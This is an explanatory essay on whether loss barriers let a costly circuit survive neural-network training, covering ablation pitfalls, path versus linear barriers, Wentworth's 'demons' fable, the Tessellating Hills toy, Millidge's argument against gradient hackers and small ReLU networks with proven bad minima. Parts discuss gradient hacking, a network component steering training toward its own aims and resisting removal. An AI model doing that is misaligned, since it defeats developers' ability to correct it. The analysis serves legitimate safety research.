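# Whether loss barriers can protect a costly circuit from removal by training

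## What it means for a loss barrier to protect a circuit

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a fixed collection of examples. If the weights are coordinates on a map and the loss is altitude, the terrain is the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill across it. A loss barrier is high ground between one setting of the weights and a better one, so the walk between them has to go up before it can go down.

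Researchers use the term "circuits" for the parts of a trained network that do recognizable jobs. Most circuits are presumably there because they lower the loss. But a circuit could raise the loss and still survive training, because every way of removing it crosses a loss barrier. This possibility affects what we can infer from a finished training run. Long enough training should remove most of what raises the loss unless barriers protect it, in which case a network can keep such a circuit indefinitely while its flat training curve makes training look finished.

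### Weights, loss and noisy descent

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build a network up from neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and constants, and $\Phi_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. With $m$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, the loss is the average discrepancy

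$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\Phi_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ might be the squared difference. The average runs over the training examples and nothing else, so a circuit that acts only on other kinds of input does not register in it. Many training recipes also add a penalty on the size of the weights, $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ with a small $\lambda$. Since the optimizer lowers the sum, the sum is the training loss, and it can matter a good deal whether the penalty is in or out.

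Gradient descent lowers $L$ by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest ascent, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move against it. Calculating the gradient over millions of examples takes a lot of compute, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a random minibatch of $B$ examples. The estimate is right on average but slightly wrong in any single step, so with a fixed learning rate the weights keep jittering around a minimum. According to *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the ratio $\eta/B$ controls the strength of the jitter when batches are small. This ratio is usually called the effective temperature, by analogy with the jiggling of a warm particle. Above some critical batch size, it no longer predicts the strength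 of the jitter well.

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard names for points on the map where the slope is zero. A point is a global minimum if no other setting of the weights has lower loss, and a local minimum if no nearby setting does. A saddle is a point of zero slope that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls on the other two.

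### An ablation result that misleads

A circuit is a set of weights in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. It is costly if some other setting of the same network's weights lacks the circuit and has lower training loss. This definition compares two complete settings of the weights, whereas ablation, a standard experiment in the study of network internals, switches the circuit off and leaves all other weights as they are. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the usual technique, which is to replace a component's output with something else and measure how much performance suffers.

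Ablating a costly circuit can make the loss much worse. Suppose the correct output is zero, a circuit contributes $a = 1$ to the output, and another part of the network compensates with $c = -0.8$. If the loss is $(a+c)^2$, it equals 0.04. The circuit is costly because the loss would be zero if $a = c = 0$. But setting $a$ to 0 while leaving $c$ unchanged raises the loss to 0.64, sixteen times its old value. This increase alone doesn't show that the network needs the circuit, or that training would have to raise the loss before it could improve on the circuit.

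Gradient descent, by contrast, lowers the loss at every step. The slope is $2(a+c) = 0.4$ with respect to both weights, so both fall by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to $a = 0.96$, $c = -0.84$ and a loss of 0.0144. Each later step shrinks the remaining error $a+c$ by 40%, and the weights converge on $a = 0.9$, $c = -0.9$, where the loss is zero. The bad ablation result is not evidence of a barrier, because it came from moving one weight a long way while holding fixed the other weight that offset it.

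In this example, training leaves the circuit at nine tenths of its old strength. By the definition, the circuit is no longer costly, because the loss is zero and cannot go lower. Every point with $a = -c$ has zero loss, and the gradient vanishes along that line, so training does not reduce $a$ any further.

A penalty on weight size changes this. Add $0.01\,(a^2+c^2)$ to the loss:

| Setting | $a$ | $c$ | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty |
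|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.0564 |
| Circuit ablated | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6464 |
| End of descent without penalty | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.0162 |
| Both parts gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss now slopes down towards the origin along the line that was flat, so the circuit is costly again. Petersen and Zech set the general result as an exercise. A penalty of this kind makes a quadratic loss with flat directions curve upward in every direction, which gives it a single minimum. Training therefore dismantles the circuit, but slowly. The error $a+c$ decays at a rate proportional to $4+2\lambda$ and the difference $a-c$ at a rate proportional to $2\lambda$, which at $\lambda = 0.01$ is 201 times slower. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two opposed parts take about 350 steps to lose half their size, and would take ten times as long with a penalty a tenth as large. After 100 steps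 $a$ is still about 0.74, even though the loss has no barrier.

Opposed parts like these occur in real language models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers also selected 81 other components whose outputs correspond to words about truth or falsity, and found that 52 of them were "counterweights". As the researchers weakened the signal in the main neurons, the counterweights' contributions shifted towards supporting the verdict, roughly in proportion. Several counterweights had opposed the verdict in the unmodified model. Earlier work had interpreted such shifts as self-repair, a reaction to the damage. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the coupling already existed, and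 ablation only exposed it.

Unlike $c$, the study's counterweights respond to the main neuron. Ablating that neuron weakens them, so the damage looks smaller than it should. In the toy model, $c$ stays at −0.8, so the damage looks larger than it should. The study covers one task, measured at a single word of output, and it measures pushes on an answer rather than training loss. It therefore shows that opposed parts exist in trained models, but not whether any of them is costly.

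### Straight lines and other routes

A better comparison sets the present weights $\theta_a$ against a complete, better setting $\theta_b$ that lacks the circuit. The cheapest way to look at the ground between them is to blend the two settings in varying proportions and compute the loss of each blend. The result is the linear barrier, which Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, write, after earlier work by Entezari and colleagues, as

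$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big(L\big(t\theta_a+(1-t)\theta_b\big)-\big[\,tL(\theta_a)+(1-t)L(\theta_b)\big]\Big).$$

The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other. Some researchers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses. The two networks have linear mode connectivity if $B$ is close to zero, and mode connectivity if a low-loss path, straight or curved, joins them.

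Training has no obligation to follow the straight line, however. The quantity that matters is the path barrier, the least rise above the starting loss that any continuous path to a better, circuit-free setting must accept:

$$P(\theta_0)=\min_{\gamma}\,\max_{0\le t\le 1}L(\gamma(t))-L(\theta_0).$$

The minimum is over all continuous paths $\gamma$ from the present weights $\theta_0$ to a setting that lacks the circuit and has lower loss. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, define nearly the same quantity for any local minimum and call it the "obligatory penalty" for moving to lower loss. Their paths may end at any point with lower loss, even one where the circuit survives, so a barrier to removing the circuit has to be defined using only endpoints that lack it.

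If $P$ is positive, an idealized optimizer that takes tiny steps and never increases the loss cannot reach any better setting without the circuit, so the circuit is strictly protected. If $P$ is zero, some route is open, and a barrier is not what keeps the circuit in place. A linear barrier $B$ is the height of only one route. When the far end of that route has the lower loss, $B$ is at least $P$, but it can be far larger, even when $P$ is zero. Both must be remeasured as the network changes, because descent may first lead to a local minimum where the circuit is still present, and the climb then counts from that minimum.

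In practice, the loss along a straight line between two networks can differ greatly from the loss along the route training takes. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (2018) found that the highest point on the straight line often greatly overestimates the true barrier, even over short distances. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) took snapshots of networks during training and drew straight lines from each snapshot to the finished network. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the lines crossed loss barriers from about iteration 256 of 112,590, even though training had gone from those same snapshots to the same finished network. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights and the design of the network, and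 came to doubt that barriers on such lines are of much use for judging whether optimization succeeds.

Path barriers are much harder to measure. A computer can find the lowest path on a fine grid when there are two or three weights, but not when there are millions. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, instead bent a straight line step by step toward lower loss. The highest point on the bent path gives only an upper bound on the true barrier. Finding a path with no rise in loss therefore refutes the barrier, but a search that fails may have missed such a path. Establishing a barrier requires a proof or a landscape small enough to search completely.

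The proofs usually concern a related notion, the spurious valley. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) takes all settings with loss at or below some level and divides them into connected regions. A region that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley, and any path from it to a global minimum must raise the loss above that level. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, every point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. Some small networks provably have this property and others provably lack it. The property does not guarantee that training will remove a circuit. For example, the landscape $(a+c)^2$ has no spurious valleys, but the global minimum that descent reaches still contains the circuit. Nor does a spurious valley guarantee that a circuit is protected, since a network inside one may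 be able to lose that circuit without leaving the valley.

### A second weight opens a way round

A landscape with one weight can have a barrier in the full sense. Let a positive $a$ stand for a network with the circuit and a negative $a$ for one without it, and let

$$L(a)=(a^2-1)^2+0.3a+0.4.$$

The loss has zero slope at three points: a local minimum near $a = 0.96$ with loss 0.69, a peak near $a = 0.08$ with loss 1.41, and the global minimum near $a = -1.04$ with loss 0.09. Gradient descent with small steps, started anywhere to the right of the peak, ends at 0.96. Removing the costly circuit requires crossing the peak, so the path barrier is 1.41 − 0.69 = 0.72. The linear barrier is higher, at 0.99, because its formula subtracts a weighted average of both end losses rather than the loss at the start. In the other direction, from the global minimum to the local one, the barrier is 1.32.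 Of these three numbers, only 0.72 measures how much the loss must rise before the circuit can be removed.

Now give the network a second weight, $b$, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b)=(a^2+b^2-1)^2+0.3a+0.4.$$

The loss along the line $b = 0$ is unchanged. In the full plane, though, the low-loss region is now a ring around the origin that slopes gently down towards negative $a$, with the old peak in the middle. The old local minimum at $a = 0.96$ is now a saddle, because the loss still rises if $a$ moves but curves downward along $b$, with a second derivative of about −0.31. From there the weights can follow a circle of radius 0.96. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41 a quarter of the way round and to 0.12 at the far side, and a short step outward brings it to 0.09. The loss never rises along this path, so the path barrier is zero. The straight line between the same two points still crosses the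 peak, where the loss is 1.41, and the linear barrier is still 0.99.

The slope with respect to $b$ is $4b(a^2+b^2-1)$, which is zero whenever $b$ is zero. Gradient descent that starts exactly on the line $b = 0$ therefore stays on it and stops at the saddle, even though moving along $b$ would lower the loss. Any disturbance along $b$ lets the weights escape. At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement near the saddle grows by about 3% per step, so one of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 150 steps, and the weights then move around the ring. In ordinary training, random starting weights and minibatch noise usually supply the disturbance.

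Large networks have an enormous number of extra weights, but the example does not show that some of them always act as $b$ does. If the second weight had entered as a separate term, with loss $L(a) + b^2$, every path to the better minimum would still have had to cross $a = 0.08$ at a loss of at least 1.41, and the barrier would have stayed at 0.72. Extra weights lower the barrier only if they give the network another way to change from one computation to the other. That depends on the architecture and the data, and has to be checked case by case.

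### Three questions and four reasons for persistence

Anyone who claims that a barrier protects a circuit owes answers to three questions.

1. Does the component raise the loss that training lowers? Poor performance on some other test is not enough, and neither is a good or bad ablation score.
2. Is there a barrier on every route, or only on the straight one?
3. Did ordinary training remove the component, and how fast?

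The last question needs a time scale because a circuit's survival up to some training step is weak evidence that a barrier protects it. At least four things can keep a circuit in a network, and three of them involve no barrier in the strict sense.

A true barrier exists when $P$ is positive. Even then, it gives absolute protection only if descent has no noise and takes small steps. Noisy training can stay in a worse state, called metastable, until noise carries it over the barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) borrows a law from chemistry for the average waiting time, which grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by the effective temperature. With the barrier of 0.72 and a temperature of 0.1 in the same units, the exponential factor is about 1,300; at half that temperature, it is about 1.7 million. The form of the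 law is open to dispute. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports a theory in which the logarithm of the loss sets the barrier and the waiting time depends much less steeply on the learning rate. On either account, the barrier protects the circuit for a limited time, which may or may not exceed the length of the training run.

Slow progress on flat ground can look much like being blocked by a barrier. The penalized circuit in the first example took hundreds of steps to fade, even though it had a clear path downhill. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traced the lowest paths it could find between minima of a small network. It found a long, flat, slightly bumpy stretch with a sudden drop close to the global minimum, and judged this terrain extremely difficult for gradient descent. Flat ground can even stop descent altogether. Sun and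 colleagues describe a landscape with two weights, $v$ and $w$, and loss $(1+v(w-1)^2/8)^2$. The point $v = w = 1$ is a local minimum with loss 1, yet the weights could move along $v$ to negative values without changing the loss, then descend to zero loss by changing $w$. Descent does not find this route by itself. If $w$ starts 0.1 away from the minimum, it slides back, and $v$ moves by only about 0.0025.

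Noise can hold a circuit in place as well as free it. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) argues that SGD trades training loss against the entropy of the weights, roughly the number of settings they can move among, and that the learning rate controls how much entropy counts. If a higher-loss state has much more entropy, noisy training may stay there even though a downhill route exists. Noise can also hold a circuit in place through an entropic barrier, where it pushes the weights back along a flat path whose sides grow steeper. The experiments behind the free-energy account used plain SGD and varied only the learning rate, so it is uncertain how well the account applies to commonly used optimizers.

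Finally, the data may create no pressure to remove the circuit. A circuit that acts only on inputs absent from the training set does not change the average loss, and neither does one whose effect another part cancels exactly, as at $a = 0.9$, $c = -0.9$. Such a circuit may be harmful by some other standard, but without a weight penalty it is not costly, so its survival is not evidence for or against a barrier.

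Changing the training conditions helps to tell these cases apart. If a true barrier protects the circuit, more noise shortens the time the weights take to cross it. If noise is keeping the weights from moving down a gentle slope in the loss, reducing the noise lets them move down. If the loss is nearly flat, training for longer is often enough. If the data create no pressure to remove the circuit, neither longer training nor a change in noise will reliably move the weights toward removing it, and new examples or a weight penalty are needed.

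## Constructed landscapes that capture gradient descent, and the argument that real training spares nothing

The barriers in the examples so far were in fixed places, and only the starting point determined whether descent ran into one. In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) argued that some barriers can keep themselves in the path of a search and grow as it proceeds.

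Wentworth made the argument with a fable. A ball rolls down a hillside in many dimensions, with enough random jitter to hop over small bumps. A steep drop lies to one side, behind a small bump, but the bump gets taller as the ball rolls along it, until the ball has no real chance of crossing. Where two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other behind. The bumps that stay beside the ball are therefore those that control its course best. Eventually the ball creeps down a narrow, twisting path between high walls, with much lower ground out of reach. Wentworth calls the bumps that steer the ball this way "demons". Demons can arise only when the search responds only to the local slope and the space is rich enough for a feedback loop in which control over the ball leads to more control.

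Wentworth's real examples come from chemistry, genetics and management. Some molecules raise or lower the energy barriers to chemical reactions, and early in the history of life some of them happened to favor reactions that produced more of the same molecules. Some genes bias which variant a parent passes on. In both biological cases, the favored molecule or gene makes copies of itself. Weights in a network don't reproduce, so the analogy doesn't explain what would drive the loop in training. Wentworth ended by asking when such loops start and which parameters matter, and he had no answer.

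### How Tessellating Hills works

Nine days later DaemonicSigil (2020), in *Tessellating Hills*, built a landscape with the feedback loop written into its formula. It has one main coordinate, $x_0$, and $n = 16$ side coordinates:

$$L(x)=-x_0+\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j\,\mathrm{splotch}_j(x).$$

The term $-x_0$ is a steady downward slope in the direction of increasing $x_0$. Each "splotch" is a pattern of hills, the sum of five randomly chosen waves that repeat every $2\pi$ in every coordinate. The factor $\epsilon$, set to 0.0025, keeps the hills low at first. Each pattern is also multiplied by $x_j$, so pattern 7, for example, gets taller as the search moves further along $x_7$. If the ridges of pattern 7 also deflect the search towards larger $x_7$, the pattern strengthens itself.

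The search starts with all coordinates at zero, where the hills have no height at all. At each step the program computes the gradient, divides it by its own length, adds random noise and moves against the result:

$$x\leftarrow x-0.2\left(\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}+\frac{z}{\sqrt{17}}\right),$$

where $z$ holds 17 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is about as long as the gradient part of the step, but it points in a random direction and so mostly cancels over time.

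DaemonicSigil plotted one run of 5,000 steps. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns took hold, and some side coordinates grew rapidly while progress along $x_0$ slowed. From about step 4,000 the search sat in a local valley, and DaemonicSigil expected it to stay there indefinitely. The hills must have pushed the search outward, because noise alone would have spread each side coordinate by only about 2.4 in the first 2,500 steps. A rough estimate from the formula suggests that the side coordinates have to reach around 30 before typical hills are steep enough to cancel the main slope.

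### A version small enough to solve

With one side coordinate and one wave, a landscape of the same form can be worked out by hand. Let

$$L(x_0,x_1)=-x_0+0.1\,x_1\cos x_0 .$$

As long as $x_1$ stays between −10 and 10, the loss falls everywhere as $x_0$ rises, so descent steadily increases $x_0$. If noise pushes $x_1$ past 10, the wave becomes steep enough to reverse the main slope in places, and a trough with walls forms across the path. Inside the trough $\cos x_0$ is negative, so descent increases $x_1$, which makes the walls taller.

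Every route to larger $x_0$ must cross $x_0 = 3\pi/2$, where the cosine is zero and the loss is −4.71 whatever the value of $x_1$. The height of the path barrier is therefore the difference between −4.71 and the loss at the floor of the trough. At $x_1 = 20$ the floor has a loss of −5.40, so the climb out is 0.68. At $x_1 = 40$ the climb is 2.55. The loss is far lower on the other side, for example −10 at $x_0 = 10$, $x_1 = 0$. Along the floor of the trough, the loss keeps falling as $x_1$ increases, but by less than 0.1 per unit of $x_1$, compared with a slope of 1 on open ground. Training can therefore slowly lower the loss while increasing the climb needed to leave the trough.

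This trough never closes off. In DaemonicSigil's version, 80 waves cross at different angles, so a trough formed by some waves can run into a hill formed by others. This would explain why that search stopped altogether.

### Selection, or the first ridge in the way

A single wave captures the search even though it has nothing to compete with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, raised a related issue in the comments when he asked Wentworth how a landscape of demons differs from a simple crater-shaped pit. Wentworth answered that the shapes have no important inherent difference, and that he was interested in the process by which bumps compete and the ball ends up alongside the winner. For such competition to matter, a bump that steers the ball now must tend to keep steering it later. He expected no demons on a surface of unrelated random bumps, and said he was still confused about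 what, quantitatively, an environment needs to produce them. Kokotajlo restated the difference as one between an ordinary search, which falls into the first sufficiently big pit it meets, and the fable, in which the ridges compete and the best one wins.

It is unclear whether Tessellating Hills contains such competition. One commenter reproduced the capture with a single side coordinate and a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.1. DaemonicSigil worried that this version left no room for selection, but was reassured to find other random seeds that showed no capture. The commenter was not convinced, because in one of those seeds the ridges happened to lie exactly at right angles to $x_0$, and a longer run with that seed still slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. Gradient descent might simply get caught on the first suitably angled ridge it meets. The cosine example suggests that this would be enough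 to explain the capture.

How a barrier arose doesn't matter for a circuit already behind it, since the climb is the same, but it does affect how common protected circuits are. If training tended to select for barriers that trap it, protected circuits would be common even in landscapes where randomly placed barriers are rare.

As in neural network training, the toy's search uses only the local slope, changes all coordinates together, and is disturbed by noise, but most of the rest is different. A network's loss is an average over examples, and its hills come from the way weights combine to produce outputs. In the toy, DaemonicSigil added by hand the rule that moving along a coordinate strengthens one pattern. A commenter asked why natural problems should have that property, and DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and that it gave little evidence of how common demons are. The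 toy also contains no computation, so it has no circuits, and its loss has no lower limit.

Every gradient step also has a fixed length of 0.2, whereas in plain gradient descent a steeper slope produces a bigger step. As the hills steepen, movement along $x_0$ therefore makes up a smaller share of each step, even where nothing blocks it. One commenter asked whether the fixed step length explained the slowdown, and another pointed out that the hills also vary along $x_0$, so they can oppose the main slope directly. Both effects are present in the formula, and the plotted run does not show how much each contributes to the slowdown.

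The toy is also far smaller than a modern network, even in the version another commenter ran with 1,000 side coordinates for 10,000 steps. That commenter thought the search was heading for a minimum, but was unsure whether the settings suited that size. Unlike the ball, a training algorithm can go back to a saved checkpoint or restart from random weights, as a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out, so it need not stay trapped.

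### Why a component cannot exempt itself from training

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that gradient descent leaves very little room for anything that works against it, in particular a "gradient hacker", a part of a network that steers training towards its own objective instead of lower loss. He had tried and failed to build toy examples by hand, though he acknowledged that this might reflect his own lack of creativity. He limited the argument to supervised training in which a network's outputs do not influence its later training data.

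The argument rests on properties of idealized gradient descent:

- It updates every weight at once, each according to its own effect on the loss, so no differentiable part of the network can shield itself.
- It moves in the direction of steepest descent, not just in any direction that lowers the loss.
- It keeps no memory, so a component cannot earn protection by having lowered the loss earlier.
- It uses only first derivatives at the current point, so high loss further away cannot deter an update.

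Suppose a component produces an unwanted output $h$, and a connection of strength $g$ carries it to the network's answer. If the loss is $(gh)^2$ and $g$ and $h$ both start at 1, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cuts both to 0.8 and the loss to 0.41. After 100 steps, both are at about 0.15. A component that raises the loss in this way cannot keep $g$ fixed while descent reduces $h$, because descent weakens the component and its connection together.

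Steepest descent also weakens the analogy with biology. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that work, so a gene can survive as long as the organism does well enough. Millidge expected gradient hackers to appear much more readily under optimizers like this, such as genetic algorithms, than under gradient descent. Wentworth's genes and molecules both come from searches weaker than gradient descent.

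A barrier can still protect a costly circuit when all of Millidge's properties hold. In the one-weight landscape from the previous section, the circuit sits at $a = 0.96$ and a better setting lies near $a = -1.04$. The slope at 0.96 is zero, so descent has no steepest direction to follow and updates the weight by zero at every step. Two of the properties even help keep the circuit in place. Descent has no memory that could carry it over the peak, and it uses only the current slope, so it ignores distant low ground for the same reason that it ignores a distant cliff.

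Tessellating Hills passes a similar check. Its gradient term covers every coordinate, points in the direction of steepest descent, has no memory and uses only first derivatives. The search still gets caught, because the updates themselves carry it into the valley. Millidge's argument rules out a component that depends on being left out of training, but it gives no reason to expect training to remove a component at a local minimum.

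Millidge conceded that a gradient hacker might last through an entire training run in a region that is extremely flat and badly conditioned, meaning that the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. The pair of opposed weights in the previous section, under a small weight penalty, is a mild case because the error between them vanished about 200 times faster than the pair itself. His remedy is an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the curvature. On that quadratic loss, a full second-order step would remove both weights at once. But such methods rescale the gradient, which is zero at a local minimum, so they help with flatness but not with a barrier.

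He also noted that real training departs from ideal gradient descent in several ways, most of which he thought developers could observe directly. Local minima are a separate issue, because even ideal gradient descent can get stuck in them.

### Can a shallow circuit turn into a general one without a climb?

If barriers are compatible with gradient descent, the remaining dispute is whether large networks have them between different ways of computing an answer. An informal exchange on this point followed *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022), a post about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Pope proposed that training favors general circuits because they help with more examples and so are reinforced more often than shallow circuits, each of which handles only a few.

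Training has to remove the shallow circuits before a general one can take over. A commenter compared this to the growth of crystals in metal. A single large crystal would have lower energy than many small grains, but the grains can persist for geological ages because atoms have to cross an energy barrier to rearrange. Similarly, removing a shallow circuit lowers accuracy because the circuit contributes to correct answers. The reply was that a network with many weights is unlikely to have many points where every slope is zero, so some change to the weights will almost always weaken the shallow circuit while strengthening the general one.

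The commenter, drawing on experience in digital circuit design, objected that this treats the weights as independent, which they no longer are after training. In a memory chip, changing any one connection makes the chip worse, but changing many together, by adding a row and removing a column, may improve it. The commenter also could not see how to turn one standard multiplier design into a quite different one, step by step, without passing through something worse than either.

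In answer, the other side proposed to put both designs in the network and blend their outputs:

$$f_s(x)=s\,A(x)+(1-s)\,B(x),$$

with $s$ moving from 1 to 0. For squared error, and for any other loss that is convex in the output, this settles part of the question. The loss of the blend is at most $sL_A+(1-s)L_B$. If $B$ has the lower loss, the blend never does worse than $A$ alone, and the path has no climb. The commenter's response was that this isn't a move from $A$ to $B$ at all. It starts with both and prunes one. The proposer granted that two multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop side by side spontaneously.

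The crux is therefore whether $B$ can grow from nothing while $A$ is still running. Spare weights that do not yet affect the output can change freely without raising the average error, but a penalty on weight size charges for them before they are useful. Suppose $A$ leaves an error of 1, and $B$ can correct it only through three weights in a row, so that the training loss is

$$(1-ghk)^2+0.01\,(g^2+h^2+k^2).$$

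With all three at zero, the loss is 1. This is a true local minimum, because any small change adds a penalty proportional to its square, while the benefit, a product of three small numbers, is smaller. With all three near 1, the loss is about 0.03. Every path between the two settings raises the loss at some point, but the lowest path raises it by only about 0.000001, which would hardly hold back noisy training. The loss is also very flat around zero, which would probably delay $B$ far more than the barrier would. The calculation supports neither side in general, because it assumes spare weights that $A$ does not use. If $B$ has to reuse $A$'s weights, the blending argument no longer applies and the barrier could be large.

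*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* suggests instead that circuits can persist without a loss barrier. Once training has found a strategy that lowers the loss reasonably well, refining it is easier than overhauling it, even if a simpler strategy exists. Networks would therefore tend to end up with combinations of shallow circuits. But a simpler strategy doesn't necessarily have lower training loss, so the circuits that persist may not be costly.

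Commenters on Pope's post ran some small experiments in which they raised the learning rate once a network had memorized its examples, which should help if noise is what gets it past memorization. In one run on modular addition, a tenfold increase cut the phase after memorization from about 1,700 steps to 150. No increase helped on a task with permutations, and a fivefold increase on modular division destroyed the progress already made. A higher learning rate adds noise but also speeds up movement over flat ground, so the successful run is not evidence of a barrier. Pope's report that some grokking still happens without regularization and with every example in each batch, though much less of it, is more informative. Training can apparently get from memorization to at least partial generalization without minibatch noise, which counts against a high barrier on every route. A low barrier is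 still possible, because steps of finite size can jump over small bumps.

### The three questions

**Does the component raise the training loss?** The toy landscapes are built so that lower loss always exists elsewhere, but they show a position persisting, not a circuit. Whether a shallow circuit raises the loss depends on how well it fits the training data. If it already gives every training example its correct answer with full confidence, a general circuit can lower the training loss only by reducing the weight penalty.

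The cosine landscape has a barrier on every route, as the line at $3\pi/2$ proves. In the landscape with 16 side coordinates, DaemonicSigil inferred a valley from a search that had stopped, without looking for other ways out. Shallow circuits may or may not have a barrier on every route, depending on whether the replacement can grow in weights of its own. Nobody in the exchange measured a path in a trained network.

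**Did ordinary training remove it, and how fast?** In the plotted run of Tessellating Hills, the optimizer stayed caught for the last 1,000 steps, but its step rule differs from plain gradient descent. In the modular addition run, the network was generalizing by about step 2,000 at the normal learning rate. The commenters tracked accuracy, which shows that a general solution took over but not how much of the shallow circuitry was left.

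## Small networks with proven bad minima, and what extra neurons do to them

Barriers between different ways of computing an answer have been proved to exist in some very small networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained networks of up to 20 neurons to copy a target network. They proved that training can end at a setting from which every path to a better one first raises the loss. Their experiments suggest that adding one or two extra neurons removes most of these bad minima, at least at the sizes they tried.

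### A network with one neuron facing the wrong way

Each neuron in these networks applies the ReLU function, written $[z]_+$, which equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The target network adds up $k$ such neurons. Their weight vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so with suitable coordinates the target is just the sum of the positive inputs:

$$[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ + \dots + [x_k]_+.$$

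The trained network computes $\sum_{i=1}^{n}[w_i\cdot x]_+$, and training adjusts the vectors $w_i$. The loss is half the squared difference between its output and the target's, averaged over standard normal inputs. This average has an exact formula, so training has no minibatch noise, and there is no penalty on weight size. If $n = k$, the loss is zero when the vectors $w_i$ are the target's weight vectors in any order.

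With six neurons in both the trained and target networks, 3 of 1,000 gradient descent runs failed to recover the target network. All three reached the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons. Five neurons had each nearly learned one target neuron, but they also gave $x_1$ a weight of 0.31. The one assigned to $x_2$, for example, gave $x_2$ a weight of 0.99. The sixth neuron should have learned $x_1$ but gave it a weight of −0.60, which has the wrong sign.

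This arrangement partly works because $[x_1]_+ = x_1 + [-x_1]_+$. Each of the five neurons is active on about half of all inputs, so together they contribute about $0.77\,x_1$ on average. This contribution is unwanted when $x_1$ is negative, and the flipped neuron cancels much of it. The six neurons therefore form an identifiable circuit that handles $x_1$ in a roundabout way. The circuit is costly because the network has a loss of 0.025 with it, while a setting without it has zero loss. The network is still a fair approximation, since one that always gave the average answer would have a loss of about 1.02.

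As in the earlier toy model, ablation is misleading here. With the published weights, switching off only the flipped neuron raises the loss to about 0.18, seven times its old value.

### How a computer proved the barrier

A run of gradient descent stops where the slope is very small, which doesn't prove that a minimum is nearby. Safran and Shamir closed the gap with three numbers that they bounded at the stopping point: the length $\epsilon$ of the gradient, the smallest curvature $\lambda$ in any direction, and a limit $B$ on how fast the curvature can change. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

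$$-\epsilon t+\frac{\lambda t^2}{2}-\frac{B t^3}{6}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny and $\lambda$ is positive, this expression is positive over some range of $t$. The stopping point is therefore the center of a small sphere on which the loss is everywhere higher than at the center. There must be a local minimum inside the sphere, and any continuous path out must cross the sphere, so the path barrier is positive.

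For the six-neuron network, the smallest curvature is at least 0.0047. The true minimum lies within about a ten-millionth of the stopping point and has a loss of at least 0.02508, so it is not a global minimum. Safran and Shamir ruled out rounding errors by doing the decisive calculations with software that guarantees the accuracy of its digits. They also extended the result to networks with more inputs than neurons and to randomly chosen target vectors, which are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions.

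### What one or two more neurons changed

The researchers ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons, with new random starting weights each time. The table shows the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum.

| Neurons in the target | Same number in the trained network | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
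| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

With 20 neurons on each side, nearly every run ended in a bad minimum. One extra neuron helps a great deal in the smaller networks, but much less as the target grows. With two extra neurons, no run failed at any size tested, although 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one or two in a thousand. The failure rate with one extra neuron climbs steeply past a target size of 12, so the same could happen with two extra neurons at larger sizes. Safran and Shamir left those sizes for later work.

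### How splitting a neuron opens a way down

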